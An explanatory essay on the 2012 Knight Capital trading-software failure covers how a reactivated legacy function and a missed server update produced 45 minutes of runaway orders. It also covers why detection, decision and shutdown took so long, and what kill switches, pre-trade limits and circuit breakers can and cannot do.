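# Recovery windows for machine-speed errors: what the Knight Capital collapse teaches

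## What is a recovery window, and how does an automated trading firm work?

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. It was meant to fill 212 small customer orders but traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million on the unwanted positions. These figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

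Knight's program was an automated operator, meaning software that takes consequential actions itself. Automated operators include both fixed trading programs and AI agents. When such software makes an error, the recovery window is the time between the error's first sign or effect and the point after which nobody can stop or reverse it without unacceptable losses. Understanding how long that window was at Knight requires knowing how an order becomes a trade.

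### Brokers and market makers

A broker carries out other people's orders to buy and sell. *Executing an Order*, an SEC guide for investors, explains that an order placed online goes to the broker, which then chooses where to send it, although many investors assume that their account connects them directly to the market. The broker may send the order to an exchange, a market maker, or an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, or it may fill the order from its own stock of shares.

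A market maker publicly quotes two prices for a stock, one at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell. Suppose it offers to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02. If one customer sells to it and another then buys from it, the firm keeps two cents a share. In return, the firm risks the price falling while it holds the shares.

Knight traded both with its own money and as an agent for others. According to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2011, market making brought in $704.5 million of the group's $1,404.5 million revenue. Knight used its own money for this business and automated models for the vast majority of the trading. Another division earned commissions as an agent between buyers and sellers, generally without using Knight's capital. Many of the market-making customers were brokers. Some retail brokers route all or much of their order flow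 to firms of this type, which FINRA's *Where Do Stocks Trade?* calls wholesalers. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees US brokers. The SEC put Knight's share at roughly ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012.

### How one order travels

Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares. According to FINRA's *How Online Stock Trading Works* (2024), the customer's broker first checks the order against its legal obligations and its own policies, then decides how to fill it. In this example, the broker passes the order to Knight.

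At Knight, the customer's whole order was called a parent order. Other parts of the firm's trading platform passed it to SMARS, Knight's order router, which is software that sends a broker's orders to exchanges and other trading venues. One venue may not have 1,000 shares on offer at a good price, so SMARS could split the parent order into several child orders, perhaps one for 400 shares at one exchange and one for 300 at each of two others. Each completed trade is called an execution.

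The router also needs a running count of executed shares. Once the count reaches 1,000, the parent order is full and the router should send no more child orders. At Knight, the faulty code ran without a working count and kept sending child orders for customers whose orders were already full.

Whatever the firm buys beyond the customer's order stays on its own books. Its net position in a stock is the number of shares bought minus the number sold. If the router buys 1,400 shares and the customer takes 1,000, the firm has a positive or "long" position of 400 and loses money if the price falls. A negative or "short" position means the firm has sold shares it does not own and must obtain later, so it loses money if the price rises.

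Market makers ordinarily hold both long and short positions. At the end of 2011, the subsidiary that ran the router held $1.78 billion of shares and other instruments and had sold short another $1.66 billion, according to Knight Capital Americas' *Statement of Financial Condition*. Its capital was $893 million. When the faulty trading ended on 1 August, the firm had unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The router had built up these positions in 45 minutes, and together they were roughly twice the size of the subsidiary's year-end positions.

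The last stage is settlement, which the SEC defines as the official transfer of the shares to the buyer's account and of the cash to the seller's. In 2012 this took place three business days after the trade, so Knight had until Monday 6 August to find the cash and shares for its trades of Wednesday 1 August. The delay gave the firm no right to withdraw, since a trade binds both sides from execution. The SEC (2024) has since shortened the interval, to two days in 2017 and to one day from 28 May 2024.

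### The four steps of recovery

Recovery from an error has four steps: detect, decide, stop and undo.

Response time is the total time it takes to detect an error, decide what to do, and stop the harm. Detection happens when a person notices or an alarm signals that something is wrong. A person with authority must then decide whether the problem is serious and what to switch off. This decision can be hard, because disconnecting a trading system also halts its legitimate business, so a false alarm loses the firm money and customers. Stopping means the system takes no further harmful action.

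The steps can differ greatly in length. At Knight, detection was fast. The SEC found that senior staff saw large positions building up as the market opened. Most of the 45 minutes passed after they had seen them.

Undoing a system's errors is separate from stopping the system, and most of it begins after the system has stopped. A firm can unwind its mistaken trades by selling the shares it did not want and buying back those it sold by mistake. It can also ask an exchange to cancel trades under the clearly erroneous rule, which applies only if the price was far enough from a reference price. Outside finance, a step like unwinding is usually called a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets an earlier one that can't be erased, such as a refund after a wrong charge. Rollback, the return of software or data to an earlier version, may repair the program but does not reverse trades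 the program has already made with other firms.

Stopping a trading error does not undo it. In a hypothetical example, a customer orders 100 shares at about $10, but the firm's router fails to track how many shares it has bought and buys 100 every second. After exactly one minute, an operator notices and shuts it off, and the buying ends at once. The firm has bought 6,000 shares, 5,900 more than the customer wanted. Its own purchases pushed the price up, so it paid an average of $10.20 for the extra shares. Selling them pushes the price down again, so the firm receives an average of $9.90 and loses $1,770. If the firm had stopped the router but kept the extra shares, it would gain or lose money with every change in their price.

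The recovery window opens at the first sign of an error, which may come before any damage. At Knight, an internal system sent the first of 97 e-mails mentioning the underlying fault at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened and the runaway trading began. It is harder to determine when the window closes, because what is "bearable" depends on who pays. A loss of $1,770 is a nuisance to a brokerage, whereas $460 million was about half the capital that Knight's subsidiary had reported seven months earlier.

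The recovery window for a single order is much shorter than the window for the whole incident. A firm can withdraw an order that is still waiting at an exchange. Once the order executes, the exchange must cancel the trade or the firm must make a new trade in the opposite direction. In a fast market, the chance to withdraw an order can disappear in a fraction of a second, while the firm may still have many minutes to save itself by stopping its trading.

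### Three kinds of automatic limit

Firms and exchanges do not rely on human response alone. They use several mechanisms that people easily confuse.

| Mechanism | Who operates it | What triggers it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade control | The broker, or an exchange applying limits chosen by the broker | An order that would break a limit on size, price or total exposure | All earlier trades, and any faulty order that falls within the limits |
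| Kill switch | The firm, or an exchange acting on the firm's instruction | A decision to halt the firm's or system's activity | All completed trades and the positions they created |
| Circuit breaker | The exchanges | A large price move in one stock or in the whole market | All completed trades, and the faulty system itself |

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from a futures industry association, lists maximum order size, maximum position during the day and price tolerance among such controls. According to slides by FIA, the trader, the broker or the exchange can apply these checks. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance for brokers, distinguishes a "hard" block, which keeps an order from the market, from a "soft" block, which holds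 it until a staff member reviews it and possibly releases it. A soft block therefore makes the process depend on how quickly a person responds.

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires US brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls of this kind. Knight was already subject to the rule when its router failed.

Exchanges offer further checks. Under Rule 7.19 in NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*, a member firm can set a maximum dollar amount for its trading in a day. The exchange adds purchases and sales together instead of subtracting one from the other. This matters for an error like Knight's, because its long and short positions came to about $6.65 billion when added but only about $350 million when netted. The firm also chooses what the exchange does when it breaks the limit: notify the firm, block its new orders, or block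 new orders and cancel most of those still waiting. If the exchange only notifies the firm, trading continues until somebody reads the message and acts.

The same rule contains a kill switch, which lets a firm instruct the exchange to immediately cancel its open orders, block new ones, or both. The actions listed in the rule apply only to orders, and none reverses a completed trade. All these exchange tools are optional, and the NYSE stated in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) that they supplement rather than replace a firm's own controls.

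A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that pauses trading after a large price move. The thresholds below are today's, not those of August 2012. For single stocks, exchanges allow trades only within a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, another SEC guide. For most stocks, the band extends 5, 10 or 20 percent above and below that average. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The pause applies on every market, and the exchange that lists the stock can extend it by another five minutes, according to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*. Separate breakers halt the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls by 7, 13 or 20 percent in a day.

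Circuit breakers respond to prices, regardless of who is trading or why. A faulty router that buys heavily in a busy stock may move the price too little to trigger a pause. Even if trading in that stock pauses, the router can keep trading every other stock. The pause protects other investors from trading at extreme prices, but it gives the firm with the fault at most a few minutes, and only in that stock.

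### Why speed matters

In the simplest case, the number of unwanted actions is the rate of action multiplied by the response time. People need about the same amount of time to read a screen, telephone a colleague and agree on what to do whether the system places one order a minute or a thousand a second.

Suppose the response takes five minutes. A clerk who mistakenly enters an order every ten seconds will have entered 30 by then, and a supervisor could go through them by hand. Knight's router obtained about 4 million executions in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second on average. At that rate, it would obtain more than 440,000 in five minutes. The SEC wrote in its order that, without proper controls, speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

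The cost of a trading error can grow faster than the number of trades, because heavy buying or selling moves the price against the firm's next trade. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by more than ten percent and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Large positions are also harder to unwind without moving the price again.

A firm can respond to this in two ways. It can shorten the response time, though only as far as people can manage, or it can cap what the system can do before anyone responds. If the invented router above could buy no more than 1,000 shares in total, the firm would end up with at most 900 unwanted shares, regardless of how fast the router bought them or how long the operator took to notice.

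## What went wrong inside Knight's order router?

Knight's router once had a limit of this kind. A function called Power Peg counted the shares executed for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the order was full. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. It accidentally broke the count in 2005, then reactivated the function by accident on 1 August 2012. The main public source on the fault is the SEC's settlement order of October 2013.

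### A retired function with a broken counter

Power Peg's counter was a piece of code called the "cumulative quantity function". After 2003, Power Peg stayed on Knight's production servers, which handled real orders, and the router could still run it.

In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps so that it could use the counter in another application. The move disconnected Power Peg from the counter. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and the defect had no effect for seven years because nobody was using it. According to the SEC, Knight could have found the defect in 2005 if it had had a written rule requiring a retest.

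*Everything but the Software* (2026), a study of software development with coding agents, uses Knight's failure as an example of a fault that crosses from one feature to another over many years. To find the fault, an engineer would have had to read the new code of 2012 and also know what old code remained on each server and whether it still worked.

### A reused flag and a missed server

Knight changed the router in July 2012 to take part in the Retail Liquidity Program (RLP), a new service at the New York Stock Exchange that offered small investors slightly better prices. The SEC approved the program on 3 July and trading was due to start on 1 August, so firms had four weeks to prepare. An observer in Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012) said that exchanges usually begin a new platform with a few test stocks, but the NYSE launched this one all at once. The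 tight schedule may have contributed to the failure but can't explain it alone, since Knight's rivals did not appear to have had similar problems, according to Fortune.

Knight used a flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order, so that the router could recognise RLP orders. It reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg instead of creating a new one. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new RLP code. This was safe only if every server received the update, because "yes" would still start Power Peg on a server without it.

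Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician did not copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and no second technician reviewed the work. Knight had no written procedures for installing code on this router, although other groups in the firm had them for their own systems. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server and prevented the event.

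Installing software in stages is meant to expose a fault on a few machines before it reaches the rest, but it gave Knight little protection because the old code would run only when an order arrived with the flag set, and the RLP did not open until 1 August. The warning e-mails began that morning, when the router processed RLP orders meant for pre-market trading.

### One order through both kinds of server

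Suppose a customer's order to buy 300 shares reaches Knight's router with the flag set to "yes". For simplicity, suppose the router sends child orders of 100 shares, one after another.

On any of the seven updated servers, the flag starts the RLP code. The first child order executes and the count rises to 100, so the server sends another. After the third execution, the count is 300, the parent order is filled, and the server stops sending child orders.

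On the eighth server, the same flag starts Power Peg. The first child order executes here too, but Power Peg never receives a count of the executed shares, so its condition for stopping is never met. The server keeps sending child orders after the customer has all 300 shares.

| Executions so far | Updated server | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 shares bought; sends another child order | 100 shares bought; sends another child order |
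| 3 | 300 shares bought; stops | 300 shares bought; sends another child order |
| 4 | No further orders | 400 shares bought, 100 too many; sends another child order |
| 420 | No further orders | 42,000 shares bought, 41,700 too many; sends another child order |

In the actual incident, Knight made 4 million executions averaging about 100 shares each, or about 19,000 for each of the 212 parent orders. If each parent order ran for the full 45 minutes, that is about seven executions a second. At this pace, the invented order would be filled in less than half a second. The eighth server would reach the last row of the table after one minute, and after 45 minutes it would have bought about 1.9 million shares.

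Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to the router. This record may be why the customers were not harmed and Knight was left with the surplus shares. In its statement the next day, Knight Capital Group (2012) said the erroneous orders had not negatively affected clients.

### Missing checks at the router's exit

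Knight had several controls against erroneous orders, but they were in the systems that handled an order before it reached the router. The 212 parent orders were valid and passed these controls. The error arose afterwards, when the router turned the parent orders into child orders.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at that last point before the market, such as a comparison between the orders leaving the router and those that had entered it. In the example above, such a comparison could have blocked the fourth child order.

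One control limited the price of child orders to within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market when the router received the parent order. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as all 212 orders were. Even if it had applied, it would not have limited how many shares the router could buy within that price range.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the total position in its "33 Account", where the surplus shares ended up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The account temporarily held, among other things, executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. The unwanted positions on 1 August came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

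Jayanth Varma disputed the SEC's criticism of the router in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post published four days after the settlement. He argued that code called only by other code would not normally carry its own checks. Once one routine has verified a customer's password, he wrote, it would be absurd for every later routine to verify it again. The comparison does not fit an order router very well, because a password stays the same as it passes through a system, while the router created new orders. No check on a parent order could show how many child orders would follow.

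Varma is more persuasive on which mistake mattered most. He considered the untested change of 2005 the biggest failure and the unreviewed installation of 2012 perhaps the least serious. If the counter had still worked, the eighth server would have run an obsolete function on 1 August, but that function would have stopped when each order was full. In its press release, the SEC (2013) called both mistakes "critical technology missteps" without ranking them. The argument for giving the missed server equal weight is that a second person could have found it in the days before 1 August, when the change to the counter was seven years old and probably forgotten.

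### The size of the trades

The 212 customer orders left Knight about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74 others. The SEC's account of the fault would explain both kinds of position. Repeating a customer's buy order thousands of times left Knight with shares it did not want, and repeating a sell order left it owing shares it did not have.

Press reports at the time tended to describe only the buying. Popper (2012) wrote in the New York Times article *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that the trades had pushed up many stocks and that the losses appeared to come from selling the overvalued shares back at lower prices. This explains the losses on Knight's long positions. On its short positions, Knight would have lost money by selling at prices that its own orders had pushed down and then paying more to buy the shares back.

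In 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20 percent of trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than five percent. Some moves were far larger. Shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before, according to Wagner's (2012) Associated Press report, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*.

### How much did Knight lose?

Published figures for the loss range from $440 million to $468 million, mainly because Knight calculated them at different times and included different costs.

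The earliest and lowest figure for the loss came from Knight, which announced on 2 August that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of approximately $440 million. Spread over 45 minutes, that is roughly the "$10 million a minute" in the opening of Popper's article.

Knight Capital Group's *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*, which gave its third-quarter results in October, put the trading loss at $457.6 million. Professional fees of $3.5 million brought the total to $461.1 million. The firm's annual report for 2012 gave a total of $468.1 million, because legal and professional costs had grown to about $10.5 million while the trading loss was unchanged.

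The SEC wrote that Knight lost "over $460 million" and attributed all of it to the unwanted positions. Knight's own accounts list a loss of $457.6 million on the positions, which is the most exact figure for the trading error alone. The SEC's figure probably comes from the $461.1 million total and includes the fees. The trading loss was about seven percent of the combined long and short positions, or $2.2 million for each customer order.

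Wagner reported a much larger figure, saying that Knight lost $764.3 million in the quarter because of the glitch. That figure includes two items that were not cash losses from the trades. One was a $143 million write-down of some of Knight's businesses, and the other was a $373.4 million accounting entry for the rescue that followed. Knight's rescuers received shares that they could convert into ordinary stock at $1.50 each, less than the market price, and accounting rules treat that discount as a dividend.

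### What the popular retellings add

The SEC's order does not describe Power Peg as a test program that bought high and sold low on purpose, although many accounts do. A likely source of that description is a theory that the market-data firm Nanex published in August 2012, more than a year before the order, and that Tyler Durden of the financial blog ZeroHedge reprinted. Nanex saw patterns of trades at the higher quoted price and then at the lower one, and inferred that Knight had accidentally released the software it used to test its new market-making program. Nanex presented this as a belief and did not mention Power Peg.

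The two stories have since merged. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), for example, calls Power Peg a "dormant test module not intended for production". The SEC described code that Knight had used to fill parent orders and that stopped once they were full, which sounds more like a tool for real trading. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account that draws partly on former insiders, describes Power Peg as an order type for market makers. The router would keep an order open at a fixed price and renew it each time it filled, until the total reached a set limit. This would explain both the name and the counter, but the writer admits to telling the story "second- or third-hand" and gives the router ten servers instead of eight.

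Another early report, Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*, was partly right. Its two unnamed sources said that a new installation had reactivated dormant software, which the SEC later confirmed. They also said that the software multiplied trades by one thousand. The SEC mentioned no multiplier, and its description of the fault rules out a fixed one, because the number of extra trades depended on how long the code ran.

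The reason the technician missed a server is less certain. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a computer science paper, states as fact that an installation script failed without warning when it lost its connection to a server. *The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a fuller version from insiders, in which the script skipped a server that was down for maintenance and then reported success. The SEC wrote only that the technician did not copy the code, which neither confirms nor rules out a faulty script. The insiders' version conflicts with the SEC's findings on timing, since it has the script updating the servers in a single day, 27 July, while the SEC found that Knight updated them over successive days. Under either version, comparing the software on the eight servers before 1 August would have revealed the old code.

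## Why did stopping it take 45 minutes when people noticed within minutes?

Knight had one more chance to find the old code before the market opened on 1 August, but nobody acted on that morning's warnings. People noticed the trouble quickly after trading began at 9:30 a.m., but Knight spent most of the 45 minutes finding the faulty program and deciding what to switch off.

### The warnings before the market opened

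At about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system began sending automated e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, a group of Knight staff had received 97 of them.

The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the fault. Someone who remembered Power Peg as a retired function could have read "disabled" as confirmation that it was off. The orders behind the e-mails were separate from the 212 that later ran out of control, and the SEC reported no unwanted trades from them. Staff therefore had no unexpected position on their screens to make them look for a cause.

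This part of the recovery window lasted 89 minutes, almost twice as long as the runaway trading. During that time, Knight could have updated or disconnected the eighth server without having to unwind any positions. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the events of that day.

### From the opening bell to the last order

The SEC's order gives no clock times between the opening and the end of the trading, so the timeline depends on newspaper reports from the following two weeks. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012), in the New York Times, compares each minute's trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange with the average for the previous seven days. Another Times article, *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012), describes what exchange officials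 and regulators did. The Wall Street Journal reported the exchange's phone calls to Knight in a passage preserved in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

| Time | Event | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Knight's staff receive 97 e-mails and do not act on them | Detecting | SEC |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the faulty orders begin within seconds | Detecting | *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* |
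| First minute | Volume is 12 percent above the recent average | Detecting | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| Third minute | Volume is 116 percent above the recent average | Detecting | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| About 9:35 | Exchange officials telephone Knight | Deciding | Slashdot |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at about six times the recent average | Deciding | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
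| Unknown | Knight removes the new code from seven servers, which makes the fault worse | Failed attempt to stop | SEC |
| About 10:15 | The faulty orders have ended and volume is close to normal | Stopping | SEC; Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as the market opened. Within minutes, other employees and exchange officials were sending alarmed messages to Knight's managers, according to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues. Exchange officials also contacted the SEC, where an employee in the market watch room sent regular alerts to senior officials. The authorities traced the problem to Knight within minutes.

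By about 9:35, the exchange and Knight's managers knew that something was wrong, and about 40 of the 45 minutes remained. If Knight's unwanted positions had grown at an even pace, they would have totaled about $740 million by then, a ninth of the final total. The real figure was probably lower, because volume rose only slightly in the first minute.

The volume figures cover everyone's trading, including that of firms that spotted the strange orders and moved quickly to profit from them, so they can't show exactly what Knight's router was doing. The peak at 9:58 may not have been the router's busiest moment, and the sharp fall afterwards does not prove that Knight had begun to stop it. That fall may explain why the Times reported in August 2012 that the trading had lasted "more than a half-hour", while the SEC later put it at about 45 minutes.

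### What Knight's staff could see

Knowing that something was wrong did not tell Knight's staff how large the problem was or which program was causing it.

The surplus executions went into the 33 Account, which also held positions from other sources. Its total grew quickly, but the total alone did not show that the router was the source. The SEC found that staff could not quickly work out what the positions were or where they came from.

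Staff watched the 33 Account on PMON, Knight's main risk monitor. PMON showed positions only after trades had executed, and it sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It didn't display limits either, so staff had to know already that the account's limit was $2 million. In heavy trading, including on 1 August, PMON ran late and its reports became inaccurate. The SEC concluded that weaknesses of this kind contributed to Knight's failure to detect quickly how severe the problem was. Staff noticed an anomaly at once, but they may have needed much longer to learn its size.

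Even with a better display, a person would still have had to stop the trading, because Knight had not connected PMON to the systems that sent orders. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and would have passed the account's limit within the first second. Only an automatic block could have enforced a limit at that speed. One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

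In a September 2012 letter to the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA urged firms to use "drop copies", duplicate trade records that a market sends to a firm outside the normal path for orders (Industry Working Group, *SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable*, 2012). Because these records are independent of the firm's trading system, the firm can compare them with its own and find a discrepancy even when that system is faulty.

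### The search for the faulty program

When the exchange called at about 9:35, Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find the problem in their systems, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* cites two unnamed people who said staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause. Bloomberg's sources may have meant the router's eight servers.

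*The Knight Capital Disaster*, the second-hand account drawing on former insiders, explains why the search may have started in the wrong place. Staff first suspected the firm's trading algorithms and shut off the new and experimental ones. They left the retail program running because its code had been on the servers for several days without causing trouble. They learned only later, from the logs, that the trading programs were sending correct orders and the router was filling them many times over.

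This version also bears on a puzzle raised in the Times, where industry experts said that a firm introducing new software would normally have its programmers on high alert that day. If the insiders were right, Knight's staff did suspect new software, but the wrong piece. Outsiders also misread the trading. The Daily Maverick reported that several market participants thought someone had meant to spread the large orders over the whole day.

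### No rule for disconnecting

Knight could have stopped the fault by disconnecting the router, or all of its trading systems, and then looked for the cause.

The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for guiding staff through a serious problem or for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The firm relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to repair the router while it was still trading. The SEC wrote that these employees needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, they had to decide during the emergency how much evidence justified a shutdown.

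David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the previous year, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai of the research firm Aite Group said that every firm where he had worked had an automatic kill switch. Knight may have had one too, since according to the insiders' account, staff used a kill switch at 10:15. If that is correct, stopping the trading was probably quick, and deciding to stop it took nearly all the time.

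A market maker also has more reason than most traders to hesitate before it stops trading. Bernard Donefer, a professor of information systems, said in Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) that market makers "are required to stay in the market", whereas firms that trade only for themselves can pause whenever they sense trouble. According to Fortune, the requirement has an exception for major errors, so Knight did not have to keep trading on 1 August. The requirement may still have made managers slower to accept that they were facing such an error, though the SEC did not give this as a cause.

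Knight normally accounted for about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares, and the router for one percent or somewhat more. Until staff knew that the router was at fault, the only sure remedy was to stop all of the firm's trading. Once they knew, they could have disconnected the router and kept much of the business running.

It is also unclear who at Knight could have ordered the router shut down. The exchange had to call several times, according to the Wall Street Journal, and the SEC did not say who took the calls or who had that authority. The exchanges' letter of September 2012 suggests this may have been a problem, since it recommends that firms have the right procedures for passing on an exchange's warning and that exchanges have contact details for employees with the authority to discuss it.

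### The repair that spread the fault

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new retail code from the seven servers that had received it correctly. Such rollbacks are a common response when trouble follows a software change.

Until then, those seven servers had handled the retail orders properly. Removing the new code left the old Power Peg code in place, and customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so all eight servers could now start Power Peg. If Knight's systems spread the orders evenly, the share of new flagged orders that ran out of control rose from one in eight to all.

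The staff had some reason to trust the earlier version, which had run without trouble until the end of July. But it had been safe only because no orders were arriving with the flag set, and flagged orders kept arriving after the rollback. To make the old software safe again, Knight would also have had to stop accepting orders for the retail program or clear the flag on them.

*The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that the losses accelerated after the rollback, and that staff then rolled back trading algorithms as well, which did not help. It also says the trouble spread to "seemingly every stock on the market", which conflicts with the SEC's count of 154.

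The SEC did not say when the rollback happened, and no published evidence establishes a link between it and the surge in volume before 9:58. The SEC counted 212 faulty orders in all and described them as orders Knight had received before the market opened. It did not say how many of them reached Power Peg only because of the rollback, or how much of the loss those orders caused.

### Why the circuit breakers stopped so little

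The exchange could see the abnormal trading but had few powers to stop it. Most of its measures applied to wild swings in price, whereas the first sign of Knight's error was trading volume, according to *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles*. The circuit breakers for single stocks also did not operate for the first 15 minutes of the day, until 9:45, when a third of the episode was over.

Some circuit breakers did later halt trading in individual stocks with significant price moves, according to a statement by Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, quoted in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). But most of the faulty trading continued. In the Industry Working Group's letter, the exchanges said this was because prices "did not dislocate significantly" despite the abnormally high volume.

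That description understates the effect on the 37 heavily affected stocks whose prices moved by more than ten percent. But a circuit breaker responds to a fast move, and a price that drifts by ten percent over 45 minutes may never move fast enough to trigger it. Some of the movement may also have happened before 9:45. In 79 of the 154 stocks, Knight's effect did not reach even the SEC's lower threshold, a price move of more than five percent with Knight making up more than a fifth of the volume. The router could trade heavily in those stocks without coming near a price limit.

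### Did Knight or the exchange end the trading?

Published accounts disagree about who stopped the orders. *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* reports that the exchange shut down Knight's trading about 45 minutes after the start. The Wall Street Journal's sources likewise said that the exchange called Knight several times "before deciding to shut the firm off". In the insiders' account, Knight itself appears to have decided to stop at 10:15. The SEC referred only to the time when "Knight stopped sending the orders", which does not show who made it stop.

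The newspapers' version has better support, since two papers reported it within two weeks and the insiders' account is second-hand. However, the Times article does not explain what power the exchange used at 10:15 that it had lacked at 9:35. Both versions could be partly true. Knight's router sent orders to several trading venues, and the New York Stock Exchange could not block orders on its competitors' markets. Even if the exchange cut Knight off, Knight may still have had to stop the orders going elsewhere.

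How long Knight took to respond depends on who ended the trading. If the exchange did, Knight had still not decided to disconnect after 45 minutes.

### The dispute over hindsight

Much of this explanation consists of things that Knight did not do. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, the web operations engineer John Allspaw (2013) objected to engineers using the SEC's order in this way to explain the accident. He accepted that the SEC had done its job, which was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules. But he argued that phrases such as "they could have" and "they failed to" describe events that never happened. People do what makes sense to them, given their goals and what they can see at the time, so an investigator has to reconstruct their view of the situation.

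He applied this to the 97 e-mails. How damning they are depends on whether Knight's system had sent such messages before and whether the recipients trusted them. After any failure, he wrote, people can find warnings that were missed. He asked whether it was surprising that engineers who had just installed new code rolled back to the last version that worked. He also asked whether readers would think Knight more prudent if the same precautions had led to a loss of only $1,000.

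These are good reasons not to blame the people who ignored the e-mails or removed the code, but they are a weaker defence of the missing limits. A reader who signed as JC replied beneath the post that the SEC had, years earlier, required automatic controls at the point where orders enter the market. The standard therefore did not come from hindsight. Allspaw answered that the rule was imprecise, and that ten trading firms would interpret a word like "appropriate" in ten different ways. That is a fair criticism of the rule, but Knight had already chosen its own limit for the 33 Account and had not made it automatic.

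Knight did notice another recent warning. In October 2011, one of its market-making desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live price quotes on the Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but the SEC criticised it for not asking more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Allspaw considered this criticism a textbook case of hindsight, because anyone can pick out the important warnings after a disaster. His objection is weaker here than for the e-mails, because Knight knew about the 2011 loss and chose how widely to investigate it.

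Allspaw doubted that reviews and written procedures could guarantee safety. He cited the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who told an SEC meeting in October 2012 that NASA had spent $100 million a year maintaining the Space Shuttle's software and that reviewers still found worrying gaps. If even that software had gaps, a trading firm needs limits that work when its software is wrong.

A case from another firm gives some support to Allspaw's view of how people respond. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, studied Tyler Capital, a London firm that had put unusual effort into reliability. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables that the firm used to monitor its US trading. The trading program ran on a server near the exchange's computers and could carry on normally. An automatic alert started a prepared procedure,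 with the head of trading in charge. He tried a manual monitoring tool, judged it insufficient and used the kill switch almost 30 minutes after the firm had learned of the problem.

Tyler Capital was not losing money during that half-hour, and Min and Borch thought a critical failure would probably have brought a much faster response. Even so, a well-prepared firm took about 30 minutes, the same delay that Lauer had called shocking in Knight's case. Tyler Capital withdrew from the market because it could no longer monitor its orders well enough, while Knight kept trading with a monitor that produced inaccurate reports.

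Varma objected to the SEC's case on other grounds. He considered the two biggest failures to be keeping the old code in 2003 and not retesting it in 2005, both before the SEC adopted the market access rule in 2010. He suspected that the SEC found it awkward to fine Knight $12 million for a technician's failure to copy a file, so it added a long list of other alleged failures. He thought many of these were unjustified, such as the router's lack of checks, which he regarded as ordinary software practice. But he agreed that Knight lacked adequate procedures for responding to incidents, the criticism most directly relevant to why the trading took 45 minutes to stop.

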